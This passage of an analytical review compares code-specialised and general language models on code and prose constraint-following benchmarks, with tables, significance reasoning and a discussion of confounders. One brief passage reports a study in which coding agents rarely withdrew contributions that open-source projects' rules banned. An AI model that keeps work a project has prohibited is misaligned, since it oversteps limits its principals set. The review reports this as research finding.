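|---|---|---|
| CodeIF, every constraint met | 28.1% | **36.5%** |
| CodeIF, Python tasks only | 28.4% | **34.2%** |
| SWE-IF, all five rules met, given in one prompt | **16.8%** | 12.8% |
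| SWE-IF, all five rules met, given one at a time | **24.2%** | 15.9% |
| SWE-IF, tests passed before any rules are added | 44.4% | **49.4%** |

SWE-IF and CodeIF give solid results in opposite directions. If the scores are again treated as independent, the generalist leads on SWE-IF by 2.7 standard errors with all rules in one prompt and by 5.0 with one rule per turn, while the coder leads overall on CodeIF by 4.4.

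The difference in size can't explain the reversal, because the models are the same in both benchmarks, and the Python row makes programming language an unlikely cause. The remaining explanations are the rules and the marking. Many of CodeIF's rules call for a particular item, such as a class with a given name, while many of SWE-IF's apply to every line or every function, so a single lapse breaks the rule. Zhong and colleagues also discarded rules that a test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed more than 90% of the time without losing correctness. GPT-4 marks the responses in CodeIF, while SWE-IF uses check functions.

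SWE-IF's individual verdicts are therefore easier to trust. Its comparison is less useful for isolating the effect of specialisation, because a 32B generalist might have done worse than the 72B one. It does show that the 32B coder's strong results on CodeIF don't carry over to every kind of rule about code. In the last row of the table, the coder writes correct programs more often than the 72B generalist but still breaks more style rules.

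### Newer pairs

Nobody appears to have published research testing constraint-following in a newer sibling pair, though a developer's release notes might contain such a test. The matched evidence on code constraints therefore comes from 2024 models, although several later studies come close to a matched comparison.

In *IFEvalCode*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-Coder with the general-purpose Qwen3 models on tasks with separate checks for correctness and for constraints. On the 810 English prompts, Qwen3-14B met the constraints 21.9% of the time and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B 17.9%, but Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote correct code more often (28.6% to 25.6%). Qwen3 is a generation newer, so its lead in meeting constraints may have nothing to do with specialisation.

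The results for the other sizes are harder to use. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B leads Qwen3-8B by 16.0% to 15.3%, but Qwen3-8B's score includes a zero on TypeScript that looks like a failed run, since the smaller Qwen3-4B scores 25% there. At 32B, the rows for Qwen3 with and without its reasoning mode are identical, and the row for Llama3.1-70B duplicates the one for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. At least some of those figures must be copying errors.

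*PACIFIC* (Dreyfuss, Abu Nassar and colleagues, 2025) tested a generalist with 235 billion parameters and a coder with 480 billion, both from the Qwen3 generation. Without running any code, the models had to work through a chain of 3 to 15 small functions, such as finding the next perfect square, and report each result. The generalist came fourth of six models and the coder fifth. But the benchmark tests how well models trace code more than how well they follow rules about writing it. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, came first even though most of its errors were failures to follow the required output format.

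Dreyfuss and colleagues also list the six models' rankings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The Qwen3 generalist ranks first of the six in both instruction following and coding, and the larger coder ranks third in both. These rankings are weak evidence for the generalist, since votes reflect everything people like about an answer.

For OpenAI, the nearest comparison is in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), which studies how coding agents treat open-source projects' rules on AI contributions. GPT-5.3-Codex and the general GPT-5.5 ran inside the same agent software. Both complied when told to run verification checks. But when the rules banned a contribution, GPT-5.5 never withdrew it in 30 cases, and GPT-5.3-Codex did so only twice. That difference could easily be chance, and GPT-5.5 is a later model into which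 OpenAI had already merged its coding line.

Other recent work on coding agents does not address this question. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OctoBench*, scored eight models on an average of 33 checks per task, but the eight do not include a general model and a code-specialised model from the same family.

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct would suit this comparison because they are the same size and generation. *CodeSimpleQA* (2025) includes both, but tests them on factual questions about programming. Running the pair through CodeIF or SWE-IF would take fairly little work, and publishing the result for each task would allow the paired calculation that the Qwen2.5 scores do not allow.

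## Comparisons between different model families

Most published comparisons test a code-specialised model from one company against general models from several others. The best general models usually meet the constraints more often, but the code-specialised model tends to write working code more often than general models that follow constraints about as well. The general models that do better on constraints are mostly newer than the code-specialised models, which do better when compared with general models released around the same time.

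### One code-specialised model among fourteen

Gunnu and colleagues drew the 1,000 Python tasks in their CIFE benchmark from four existing collections: McEval-Instruct (373 applied programming tasks), ShareGPT (265 requests from shared ChatGPT conversations), BigCodeBench (183 tasks that call on several libraries) and DS-1000 (179 data-science exercises). They worked the constraints into the wording of each request instead of listing them separately. The constraints fall into 13 categories, of which security and optimisation were the hardest for the models.

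Only one of the 14 models, DeepSeek-Coder-33B, is code-specialised. The table ranks the models by strict satisfaction rate (CSR) and also lists the soft rate (SSR) and the joint score for correctness and adherence (C2A). The last column is C2A divided by CSR, which gives the share of fully adherent answers that were also correct.

| Model | Released | CSR | SSR | C2A | Correct when fully adherent |
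|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Jan 2025 | 0.840 | 0.967 | 0.720 | 86% |
| GPT-4o | Aug 2024 | 0.656 | 0.924 | 0.479 | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | Apr 2025 | 0.638 | 0.914 | 0.310 | 49% |
| Phi-4 | Dec 2024 | 0.637 | 0.915 | 0.382 | 60% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Mar 2025 | 0.607 | 0.908 | 0.355 | 58% |
| Llama 70B | 2024 | 0.586 | 0.904 | 0.305 | 52% |
| Granite-3.3-8B, reasoning | Apr 2025 | 0.449 | 0.844 | 0.200 | 45% |
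| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 0.419 | 0.832 | 0.166 | 40% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Apr 2024 | 0.412 | 0.828 | 0.170 | 41% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | Apr 2025 | 0.393 | 0.824 | 0.152 | 39% |
| **DeepSeek-Coder-33B** | Nov 2023 | 0.358 | 0.794 | 0.172 | 48% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | Dec 2024 | 0.309 | 0.801 | 0.117 | 38% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Dec 2023 | 0.215 | 0.658 | 0.052 | 24% |
| Granite-3.1-2B | Dec 2024 | 0.177 | 0.691 | 0.055 | 31% |

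(Gunnu and colleagues call the 70B model Llama-3 in their text and Llama-3.3 in their results, so its release month is unclear.)

DeepSeek-Coder-33B ranks 11th on CSR, with a score of 0.358. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with a quarter as many parameters, scores 0.419. Calculated as for the Qwen2.5 pairs, the gap is 2.8 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On C2A, DeepSeek-Coder-33B scores slightly higher (0.172 to 0.166), but the difference is less than half a standard error.

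The two models therefore produce about the same number of answers that are both correct and fully adherent. Llama-3.1-8B meets every constraint more often, but the coder's fully adherent answers are more often correct (48% to 40%). No other model in the lower half of the table reaches 48%.

The coder scores higher than Granite-3.1-8B, a generalist from IBM, on CSR but not on SSR. This means the coder's misses are concentrated in fewer tasks, so more of its tasks have no misses.

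Gunnu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-Coder-33B's CSR drops steeply as constraints accumulate, while o3-mini's falls much later. Any model with a lower success rate per constraint would show a steeper drop, so this result alone doesn't establish a weakness specific to code-specialised models. If each constraint succeeded independently at the model's average rate, going from three constraints to ten would cut DeepSeek-Coder-33B's CSR from 50% to 10% and GPT-4o's from 79% to 45%. DeepSeek-Coder-33B would lose four-fifths of its successes and GPT-4o a little over two-fifths, even if neither had any special difficulty with long lists. A fairer test would compare DeepSeek-Coder-33B's decline with that of a generalist of similar overall adherence, such as Granite-3.1-8B.

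### Many coders, eight programming languages

IFEvalCode, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, includes far more code-specialised models. Six computer science graduates wrote its 810 problems, about 100 in each of eight programming languages, and translated each from English into Chinese. Each problem has at least two constraints on, for example, naming, code length or algorithm choice. The adherence score is the share of problems for which the code passes the constraint-checking program, so it is closer to CSR than to SSR.

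The annotators discarded questions that half of a group of models could answer correctly. Yang and colleagues name three models from that group, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7, all of which are generalists. Removing questions that generalists can easily answer may make code-specialised models look slightly better by comparison on correctness.

Qwen3 and Qwen2.5-Coder provide six comparisons at similar sizes. These are the English results, in per cent:

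| Generalist and coder size | Adherence, Qwen3 | Adherence, Qwen2.5-Coder | Correctness, Qwen3 | Correctness, Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 0.5B | **12.7** | 8.5 | 6.2 | **9.3** |
| 1.7B and 1.5B | **13.3** | 11.4 | 12.5 | **13.2** |
| 4B and 3B | **18.0** | 14.4 | 15.4 | **16.7** |
| 8B and 7B, without TypeScript | **17.5** | 15.2 | 19.9 | **27.7** |
| 14B | **21.9** | 17.9 | 25.6 | **28.6** |
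| 32B | **24.2** | 20.7 | 28.0 | **29.9** |

The 8B row leaves out TypeScript because of Qwen3-8B's apparently failed run there.

In every row, the general model follows the constraints more often and the code-specialised model writes working code more often. The Chinese results show the same pattern at all six sizes, again leaving out TypeScript for the 8B model. At 14B, for example, Qwen3 scores 23.6 on adherence against the code-specialised model's 19.6, and 26.0 on correctness against 29.9. Most of the individual gaps are small (about two standard errors for adherence at 14B, and less than that at 32B), but chance alone would be unlikely to produce the same pattern at every size.

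Much of the adherence gap comes from PHP and Shell, the language of command-line scripts. At 14B, Qwen3 obeys the constraints on 32 more English problems than the coder does, including 18 in Shell and eight in PHP. At 32B, the difference is 28 problems, of which Shell and PHP account for 25, and the two models tie in Python. On the other six languages together, the 32B Qwen3 scores 19.0% and the coder 18.5%.

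The Shell results also show that adherence alone can be of little use. Qwen3-14B's scripts obeyed the constraints on 53 of 100 problems but passed the correctness tests on only 18, so at least 35 scripts obeyed the constraints but failed the tests.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the Qwen2.5-Coder models may not have been instruction-tuned. In their list of models, Yang and colleagues link Qwen2.5-Coder to its base versions, which have had no instruction tuning, but Qwen3 to its chat versions. They also describe their own fine-tuned model, ControlledCoder, as built on the base Qwen2.5-Coder, and the starting scores they give for it exactly match those in the 32B row above. If they did test base models, the lack of instruction tuning could explain the whole adherence gap, and the table would be weak evidence about the effect of specialisation.

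Being a generalist is not enough to make a model follow constraints more reliably, since the Llama-3.1 generalists do worse than the Qwen2.5-Coder models. In English, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B beats Llama-3.1-8B by 16.0 to 10.6 on adherence, a gap of 3.2 standard errors, and by 26.7 to 18.1 on correctness. In Chinese, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B beats Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice its size, by 22.0 to 17.7 on adherence and 29.6 to 25.9 on correctness.

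The English table can't support the comparison with Llama-3.1-70B, because that model's row appears to be a copy of the coder's. The coder's figures also appear as ControlledCoder's starting point. OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini have identical figures in every column too. The rows for o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Granite-Coder-3B are exactly the same in both languages, which is very unlikely for separate runs.

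Qwen3-32B's adherence in Chinese is 23.7 without reasoning and 5.7 with it, so its duplicated English figure of 24.2 most likely comes from the run without reasoning. The pattern in the smaller Qwen pairs holds despite the copying errors, but a difference of a point or two between any two rows is weak evidence.

### Style rules and missing code

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is the only code-specialised model among the 31 tested on SWE-IF, the style-rule benchmark by Zhong and colleagues. When the prompt contains no style rules, it ranks 10th at writing code that passes the tests (49.4%). When a single prompt adds five rules, it ranks 26th at satisfying all five (12.8%). The newer Qwen3-32B scores slightly lower on the original tasks (47.6%) but much higher on the rules (20.7%).

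A general model can also program well but follow style rules poorly. DeepSeek-V3-0324, which its developer did not specialise in code, passes the tests on 50.2% of the original tasks but satisfies all five rules on only 10.9%.

*C3-Bench* (2026) tests a different skill, filling a gap in the middle of existing code according to an instruction. In 1,286 of its 2,195 Python tasks, the instruction specifies how to write the missing part, such as which algorithm or control structure to use. More than half of these tasks have three different instructions for the same gap, so a model that always writes the most familiar solution can't satisfy all three. In the other 909 tasks, the instruction specifies how much to write, such as a set number of lines or a single "if" block.

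For the first kind, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges whether the code follows the instruction, but an answer must also pass the unit tests to count as adherent, so the score resembles C2A. For the second kind, programs check the length or structure, and nobody tests whether the code works. All five models below received ordinary chat prompts.

| Model | Kind | Passes tests | Follows instruction on method | Follows instruction on amount |
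|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Coder | 49.8% | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct | Coder | 41.6% | 15.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Generalist | 47.0% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Generalist | 61.7% | 47.3% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generalist | 49.1% | 42.2% | 22.5% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B pass the tests about equally often, but GPT-4o-mini follows instructions about which method to use far more often, so programming skill alone can't explain that difference.

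The 32B coder beat the 72B generalist on CodeIF and lost to it on SWE-IF. Here it wins by a wide margin, averaging 22.8% across the two kinds of task against the generalist's 9.6%. Some of that margin may come from how the researchers built the benchmark. They derived the instructions on method from alternative solutions written by four models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct but not the 72B generalist. The coder may have found instructions based partly on its own code easier to follow. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote solutions, so it had the same possible advantage. GPT-4o-mini did not write any, although the larger GPT-4o did.

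The 72B generalist's 9.8% is also suspiciously low for a model that passes the tests on 47.0% of tasks. The model may have failed to follow the format, for example by rewriting the surrounding code instead of supplying only the missing part, but *C3-Bench* does not report a cause.

### Release date, size and maker

Release date, size and developer all confound comparisons between model families, because they differ between the models and also affect the results. Each can produce gaps as large as those between code-specialised and general models.

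Release date may be the most important difference between the code-specialised and general models. DeepSeek-Coder-33B is the oldest model in CIFE. In IFEvalCode, all 21 existing code-specialised models came out by November 2024, and all the open generalists except the two Llama 3.1 models came out later. Comparing the two groups therefore largely means comparing older models with newer ones.

Models released a few months apart can score very differently. IBM released Granite-3.1-8B in December 2024 and Granite-3.3-8B in April 2025. Both are general models of the same size, but CSR on CIFE rose from 0.309 to 0.393. That increase of 0.084 is larger than Llama-3.1-8B's lead of 0.061 over DeepSeek-Coder-33B.

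*CODEALIGNBENCH* (Mehralian, Shar and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence on release dates, although the ten models it tested are all generalists, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its 228 instructions come from 30 developers, who compared pairs of working programs and wrote the instruction that would turn the worse one into the better one. When the instruction was part of the original Python request, Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed it 47% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4, released three months later, followed it 74% of the time. Sonnet 4 also judged many of the answers and may have favoured its own. That problem doesn't affect the comparison between Google's Gemini Flash models, which improved from 41% to 55% between versions 2.0 and 2.5.

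Newer models have also had more opportunity to train on the tasks themselves. McEval-Instruct and BigCodeBench, which together supply more than half of CIFE's tasks, came out in 2024, after DeepSeek-Coder-33B's release. CIFE's added constraints are new, but a model may follow them more easily if it has already trained on the underlying task.

Model size is hard to define consistently. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, so it is about twenty times as large as a 33B code model by total parameters and about the same size by parameters used per token. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the sizes of their models. But Llama-3.1-8B beats DeepSeek-Coder-33B on CSR despite being much smaller, so something other than size must explain its lead.

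Developers also differ in their data and training methods. Qwen3-8B and Granite-3.3-8B are general-purpose models of the same size, released in the same month, but their CSRs on CIFE are 0.638 and 0.393. That gap is four times the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-33B, although Qwen3's reasoning mode may account for part of the difference.

A statistician might try to adjust for these differences with a regression, such as

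$$\text{CSR}_i = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{date}_i + \beta_2\,\log(\text{size}_i) + \gamma\,C_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where C_i is 1 if model i is code-specialised and 0 if it is a generalist, and γ is meant to capture the effect of specialisation. In CIFE, only DeepSeek-Coder-33B has a C of 1. The estimate of γ is then exactly the distance between that model's score and the score predicted from the other models. It includes everything peculiar to DeepSeek-Coder-33B, from its maker's instruction data to luck in training, and no amount of adjustment can separate those from specialisation.

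*ISA-Bench* (2026), which tests 14 open models on programming with small, unfamiliar sets of instructions, has the same limitation. The paper cautions that its comparisons between code-specialised, general and reasoning models do not control for scale, training or behaviour when generating answers.

### Comparing models of the same age

Comparing models with similar release dates removes one confounder and changes the result. In CIFE, the general model closest in release date to DeepSeek-Coder-33B is Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B, which came out a month later. DeepSeek-Coder scores 0.358 on CSR against Mixtral's 0.215, a difference of more than seven standard errors, and 0.172 against 0.052 on C2A.

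Llama-3.1-8B is the only open general-purpose model in IFEvalCode from the same period as the code-specialised models of similar size. The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of the five code-specialised models of 7 to 9 billion parameters released in 2024.

| Model | Released | English adherence | Chinese adherence | English correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (generalist) | Jul 2024 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
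| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Sep 2024 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Yi-Coder-9B | Sep 2024 | 14.6 | 13.6 | 26.4 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | Apr 2024 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 19.9 |
| OpenCoder-8B | Nov 2024 | 12.1 | 14.2 | 23.5 |
| Granite-Coder-8B | May 2024 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 17.4 |

Four of the five code-specialised models have higher adherence than Llama-3.1-8B in both languages, though three of the leads in Chinese are under one point. Yang and colleagues link to the chat versions of all of these models except Qwen2.5-Coder, so missing instruction tuning is less of a concern here. But the comparison depends on a single general model, which may be poor at these tasks.

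SWE-IF tests a larger set of general models released around the same time as a code-specialised one, and most of them followed the prompts more reliably. The code-specialised model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, was released by Alibaba in November 2024, and the study includes five general models from the preceding four months. When a single prompt contained five rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet satisfied all of them on 24.5% of tasks, GPT-4o-mini on 21.8% and GPT-4o on 20.8%, compared with 12.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Qwen2.5-72B also did better than the code-specialised model, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse, at 10.1%. GPT-4o-mini's lead is particularly hard to attribute to better programming, since it passed the tests on fewer of the original tasks than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did (46.1% compared with 49.4%).

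## What happens as rules and examples are added to the prompt

Most of the comparisons so far use a fixed set of rules, so they don't show whether code-specialised models perform worse than general models as a prompt grows. One study tests this by giving both kinds of model the same tasks with more and more instructions, and it also adds worked examples.

### Stricter prompts for the same tasks

Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request. The basic version describes the model as a highly skilled code generator and tells it to write a method from a description. Four stricter versions add these rules one at a time, each keeping the earlier ones:

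- Keep strictly to the function signature, which fixes the method's inputs and output type.
- Handle invalid inputs and runtime errors.
- Think step by step before writing, and keep the reasoning private.
- Handle enough edge cases to pass all potential unit tests.

Cheng and Mastropaolo tested OpenAI's generalist GPT-OSS-20B and the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model wrote 230 Java and 230 Python methods from CoderEval, a benchmark with unit tests. The prompt contained no examples, the same three examples for every task, or three examples retrieved from a large collection because they resembled the task. The researchers scored one answer at temperature 0, one at temperature 1 (ordinary random sampling), and the best of five at temperature 1. They tested 360 combinations in all.

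The table gives the percentage of Java tasks on which a single answer at temperature 1 passed the tests, first with the basic prompt and then with the strictest. Bold marks statistically significant changes.

| Model | No examples | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | **28.3 → 20.9** | 20.0 → 23.0 | 18.7 → 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 26.1 → 31.3 | 14.3 → 18.3 | **9.6 → 18.3** |
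| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 36.5 → 38.7 | **9.6 → 24.3** | **17.0 → 32.6** |
| GPT-OSS-20B (generalist) | 37.8 → 42.6 | **18.3 → 32.2** | **27.8 → 44.8** |

Without examples, the strictest prompt hurt the smallest coder, the 1.5B model, and may have slightly helped the generalist, GPT-OSS-20B. The significance test compares the two prompts' results task by task. The published figures imply that the 1.5B coder solved 11 tasks only with the strictest prompt and 28 only with the basic one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. GPT-OSS-20B solved a net 11 more tasks with the strictest prompt, which could be due to chance.

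Size explains the difference between those two rows better than specialisation does, because the 7B and 32B coders, like the generalist, scored higher with the strictest prompt. At temperature 0, the 32B coder gained slightly more than GPT-OSS-20B (2.2 points to 0.4), though neither gain was significant.

### Examples that do harm

With retrieved examples, the strictest prompt helped GPT-OSS-20B and the 32B coder by almost the same amount. GPT-OSS-20B, the general model, gained 45 tasks and lost 6, and the coder gained 42 and lost 6.

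Most of this improvement makes up for the drop the examples had caused. With the basic prompt, retrieved examples cut the 32B coder's score from 36.5% to 17.0%, and fixed ones cut it to 9.6%. Even with the strictest prompt, the coder did worse with examples than without them. GPT-OSS-20B did slightly better with retrieved examples than without (44.8% versus 42.6%), but the difference is only five tasks.

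Cheng and Mastropaolo suggest that the larger code-specialised models have already learned strong conventions for writing Java, and that examples introduce competing ones. The signature rule alone produced 60 to 70% of the 32B coder's gain in the two columns with examples. A model that copied an example's interface instead of the task's would fail the tests, and this rule would correct that mistake. Cheng and Mastropaolo did not check whether this happened.

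The generalist and the large coder differ most clearly when given five attempts at each task. Adding fixed examples to the basic prompt reduced the share of Java tasks solved at least once from 48.7% to 45.7% for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 42.6% to 22.2% for the 32B coder. GPT-OSS-20B evidently still wrote a usable answer in some of its attempts, while the coder often failed all five. Stricter prompts brought the coder back to about 42%.

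That is some evidence that a code-specialised model is easier to mislead with poor examples. It isn't strong evidence, because the 1.5B coder lost only about five points in the same comparison. GPT-OSS-20B is also the study's only generalist, and it is newer than the coders and comes from another company.

In Python, the 32B coder's single-answer scores stayed between 21.7% and 26.5% across all prompts and example types, whereas in Java they ranged from 7.0% to 42.6%. The only significant changes in Python were for the 1.5B coder when it had five attempts, and some were gains and others losses. Cheng and Mastropaolo attribute the contrast to Java's longer syntax and stricter types, which leave more for instructions to affect. The retrieved examples also came from a different collection for each language, so the Java ones may have been less suitable.

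### Passing tests and obeying rules

Cheng and Mastropaolo measured whether code passed tests, so their results show how rules affect functional correctness but not how often the models obeyed them. A model could follow the rule about invalid inputs and still fail because its code threw an error where the tests expected something else. The 1.5B coder's decline might therefore come from ignoring the rules, or from writing worse code while trying to obey them.

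One case from the study shows how widely the two measures can diverge. The 32B coder had to write a Java method that reads a stream of data into a buffer. When the prompt asked for error handling, the code rejected a missing stream and closed the stream afterwards, as a careful programmer would. It failed the tests, apparently because an extra line reset a field called "position". When the prompt also asked for private reasoning, the model wrote the same code without that line, and it passed.

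The rules are also hard to use as a test of adherence. A checker can compare a signature with the one requested, but "handle sufficient edge cases" is closer to an aim than a constraint. Nobody can verify private reasoning from the answer. If a model did write out its reasoning, the researchers might have removed it when they stripped out extra text before running the code.

Zhong and colleagues measured both correctness and adherence as they added style rules to Python tasks. On the tasks from BigCodeBench, one rule reduced the share of programs that passed the tests by an average of 2.5% relative to the share without rules. Five rules given at once reduced it by 5.8%. When the models received the five rules one at a time, they revised their code after each rule and could break working code each time. They obeyed more of the rules this way, but the reduction was 9.3%.

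The effect of adding rules varied widely between models. With five rules in one prompt, o4-mini produced 9.6% fewer passing programs, while Claude 4 Opus produced 2.1% more. Models also followed rules in the middle of the list less reliably than those at either end, so adding a rule can make models less likely to follow another by moving it toward the middle.

### Stacking constraints and correcting mistakes

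In *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built tasks in which each version adds one constraint to the previous version. The benchmark, MultiCodeIF, covers 14 programming languages. The constraints in this part of it concern data structures, such as using a binary search tree or limiting a list to 100 elements. The table gives the share of tasks on which a model satisfied every constraint.

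| Model | One constraint | Four constraints | Share of successes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 18.8% | 34% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.3% | 20.6% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.2% | 14.5% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.8% | 13.9% | 31% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.8% | 10.9% | 26% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 54.5% to 18.8%, is for GPT-4o on this one category, but every model shows a similar decline. Some of the fall occurs because errors compound as constraints are added, but the models also became worse at individual constraints. GPT-4o satisfied 54.5% of individual constraints when each task had one and 42.4% when each had four.

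As constraints were added, DeepSeek-V3 kept no larger a share of its successes than Qwen3-1.7B, which has several hundred times fewer parameters. A high score on single constraints therefore poorly predicts how well a model will follow several at once. All five models are general-purpose, so steep declines are not unique to code-specialised models.

Duan and colleagues then tested whether models could correct their mistakes. If an answer broke a constraint, the model received the request again, along with its previous code and the constraint it had broken. Over four rounds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 63.0% to 83.4% and GPT-4o's from 62.1% to 78.6%. Each model improved most in the first round, by more than eight points, and by only about one point in the fourth.

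The starting scores match those for tasks with a single constraint, so the improvement may not carry over to long lists of constraints, where fixing one violation can cause another. There was also no comparison group that tried again without feedback, and some answers would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway.

For someone choosing a model, this makes the first answer less important when a check function can find violations automatically. A code-specialised model that starts a few points behind a generalist could catch up if it responds better to corrections. Duan and colleagues tested no code-specialised models, so their results can't show whether this happens.

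### Rules that go against a habit

The content of a rule can matter more than its length or wording. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) compared the same constraints written as full sentences, short phrases and compressed tags, such as "[F]React" for using the React web framework. The full sentences averaged 428 characters per task and the tags 122, yet models satisfied 97.0% of constraints with the sentences and 97.2% with the tags.

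A much larger difference appeared between ordinary constraints and those that opposed the way a model would normally write the code. In 247 runs with six constraints each, models satisfied 99.8% of the ordinary constraints and 90.5% of the opposing ones. (Tang calls these figures CSR, but they are averages over constraints and so correspond to SSR.) Tang attributes 36 of the 47 failures to models falling back on their usual pattern.

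All 36 violations involved the styling of web pages. In two tasks, the prompt required CSS Modules, which keep styling in a separate file, or banned inline styles, which are written directly into the page's components. Models broke the rule in 17 of 21 runs on one task and 19 of 21 on the other, usually by writing inline styles. The evidence from the first task is weaker than it looks, because another rule required the whole answer to be a single file. Tang counts five further failures on that task as conflicts between the two rules, but every run had this conflict.

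A follow-up with Claude Opus tested eight bans outside web styling, such as no logging module and no f-strings (a common way to insert values into text in Python). The model followed seven of them every time. It broke the ban on urllib, Python's standard library for web addresses and requests, in all nine runs. It wrote the network connection by hand, as the prompt required, but used urllib to split up the web address. It seems to have fallen back on habit in a minor step where the ban was easy to overlook.

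In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in 12 newer models working as coding agents. They reran tasks without a given rule to see what agents did by default, and relied on human judgement where they lacked such evidence. Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on rules that opposed its usual behaviour than on all rules together. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, scored 85.9% overall and 78.6% on the opposing rules.

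The average gap of 5.8 points understates the difference, since the overall score includes the opposing rules, which made up about 52% of the verdicts. If A is the overall score, P the score on opposing rules and w their share of the verdicts, the gap between the other rules and the opposing ones is

$$\frac{A-P}{1-w} \approx \frac{5.8}{0.48} \approx 12 \text{ points}$$

Habits could easily distort a comparison between generalists and code-specialised models. A code-specialised model trained on large amounts of tidy Python may use snake_case whether or not the prompt asks for it, so a benchmark that asks for snake_case would credit the model with following the rule. If the prompt asks for camelCase instead, the same habit would lower the model's score. A fair test would first record what each model writes without the rule, and then compare the models on rules that both would otherwise break.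 Neither Tang nor Huang and colleagues compare the two kinds of model this way.

### Obeying an instruction that is wrong

Following instructions more closely helps only if the instructions are right. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models repaired 538 faulty Python programs. Some prompts included a correct diagnosis of the fault, while others confidently identified the wrong part of the code as faulty and told the model to change it.

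One program traces a path around a grid and calls a method named "to_back", but the programmer had misspelt the name in the definition. The wrong diagnosis placed the fault in how the program turns right. Qwen3-Coder changed the right turn as instructed, and the resulting program passed 5 of 99 tests. Given the correct diagnosis, it fixed the name and the program passed 30, so there were evidently other faults.

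When Jaiswal and colleagues separately asked the models whether the wrong diagnoses were correct, the models overwhelmingly answered no, yet they often followed those diagnoses anyway. This doesn't necessarily mean that a model had detected the error while writing the code. Asking whether a diagnosis is correct prompts a model to check it, but an instruction to repair the program may not.

Jaiswal and colleagues report counts for each model that allow a rough comparison of general and code-specialised models, though they don't make that comparison themselves. Of the programs a model repaired with the correct diagnosis, the last column gives the share it failed to repair with the wrong one.

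| Model | Kind | Repaired, correct diagnosis | Repaired, wrong diagnosis | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Coder | 96.3% | 85.3% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Coder | 73.8% | 58.2% | 30% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Generalist | 90.0% | 65.6% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Generalist | 90.1% | 60.0% | 36% |
| GLM-5 | Generalist | 86.6% | 56.1% | 40% |

The two code-specialised models have the smallest losses, but Qwen3-Coder's is almost the same as Kimi K2.5's. Only GPT-5.3-Codex has a clearly smaller loss, and it had an advantage because it ran with a low level of reasoning while the other four models had reasoning turned off.

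The losses also combine two effects, since a wrong diagnosis both misleads a model and leaves it without useful help. GPT-5.3-Codex may have needed less help because it is a stronger programmer. The three open models (Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5) did worse with the wrong diagnosis than with none, so it misled them.

In a further experiment, Jaiswal and colleagues took programs that a wrong diagnosis had made worse and gave the model up to five more wrong diagnoses, each based on the latest code. They then let the model try to repair the damage without further misleading advice. Qwen3-Coder had the most programs it could not repair, and GPT-5.3-Codex had the fewest. Since these are the two coders, the results give no reason to think that code specialisation itself makes a model more or less likely to follow a bad instruction.

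## Constraints on prose and data formats

The general and code-specialised versions of Qwen2.5 7B scored almost the same on CodeIF, Yan and colleagues' benchmark of rules about code. On rules about prose, the general version scored almost 15 points higher. Results are more mixed for rules about data formats such as JSON, where how the prompt states the rules can matter more than which kind of model is used.

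### How IFEval works

IFEval is the most widely used test of whether models follow rules about prose. It is the set of 541 prompts that Dong and colleagues rephrased to test reliability. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) counts 25 types of instruction in IFEval, including restrictions on letter case and keywords, all of which a program can check.

One prompt in a copy of IFEval on Hugging Face asks for a summary of the Wikipedia article on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli. The summary must have at least 300 words, no commas and at least three highlighted section titles. A program can count the words and highlights and search for commas. IFEval doesn't check the historical content, so a response on an unrelated topic could pass. It therefore measures almost nothing but whether a model follows the constraints, and programming skill gives little direct help.

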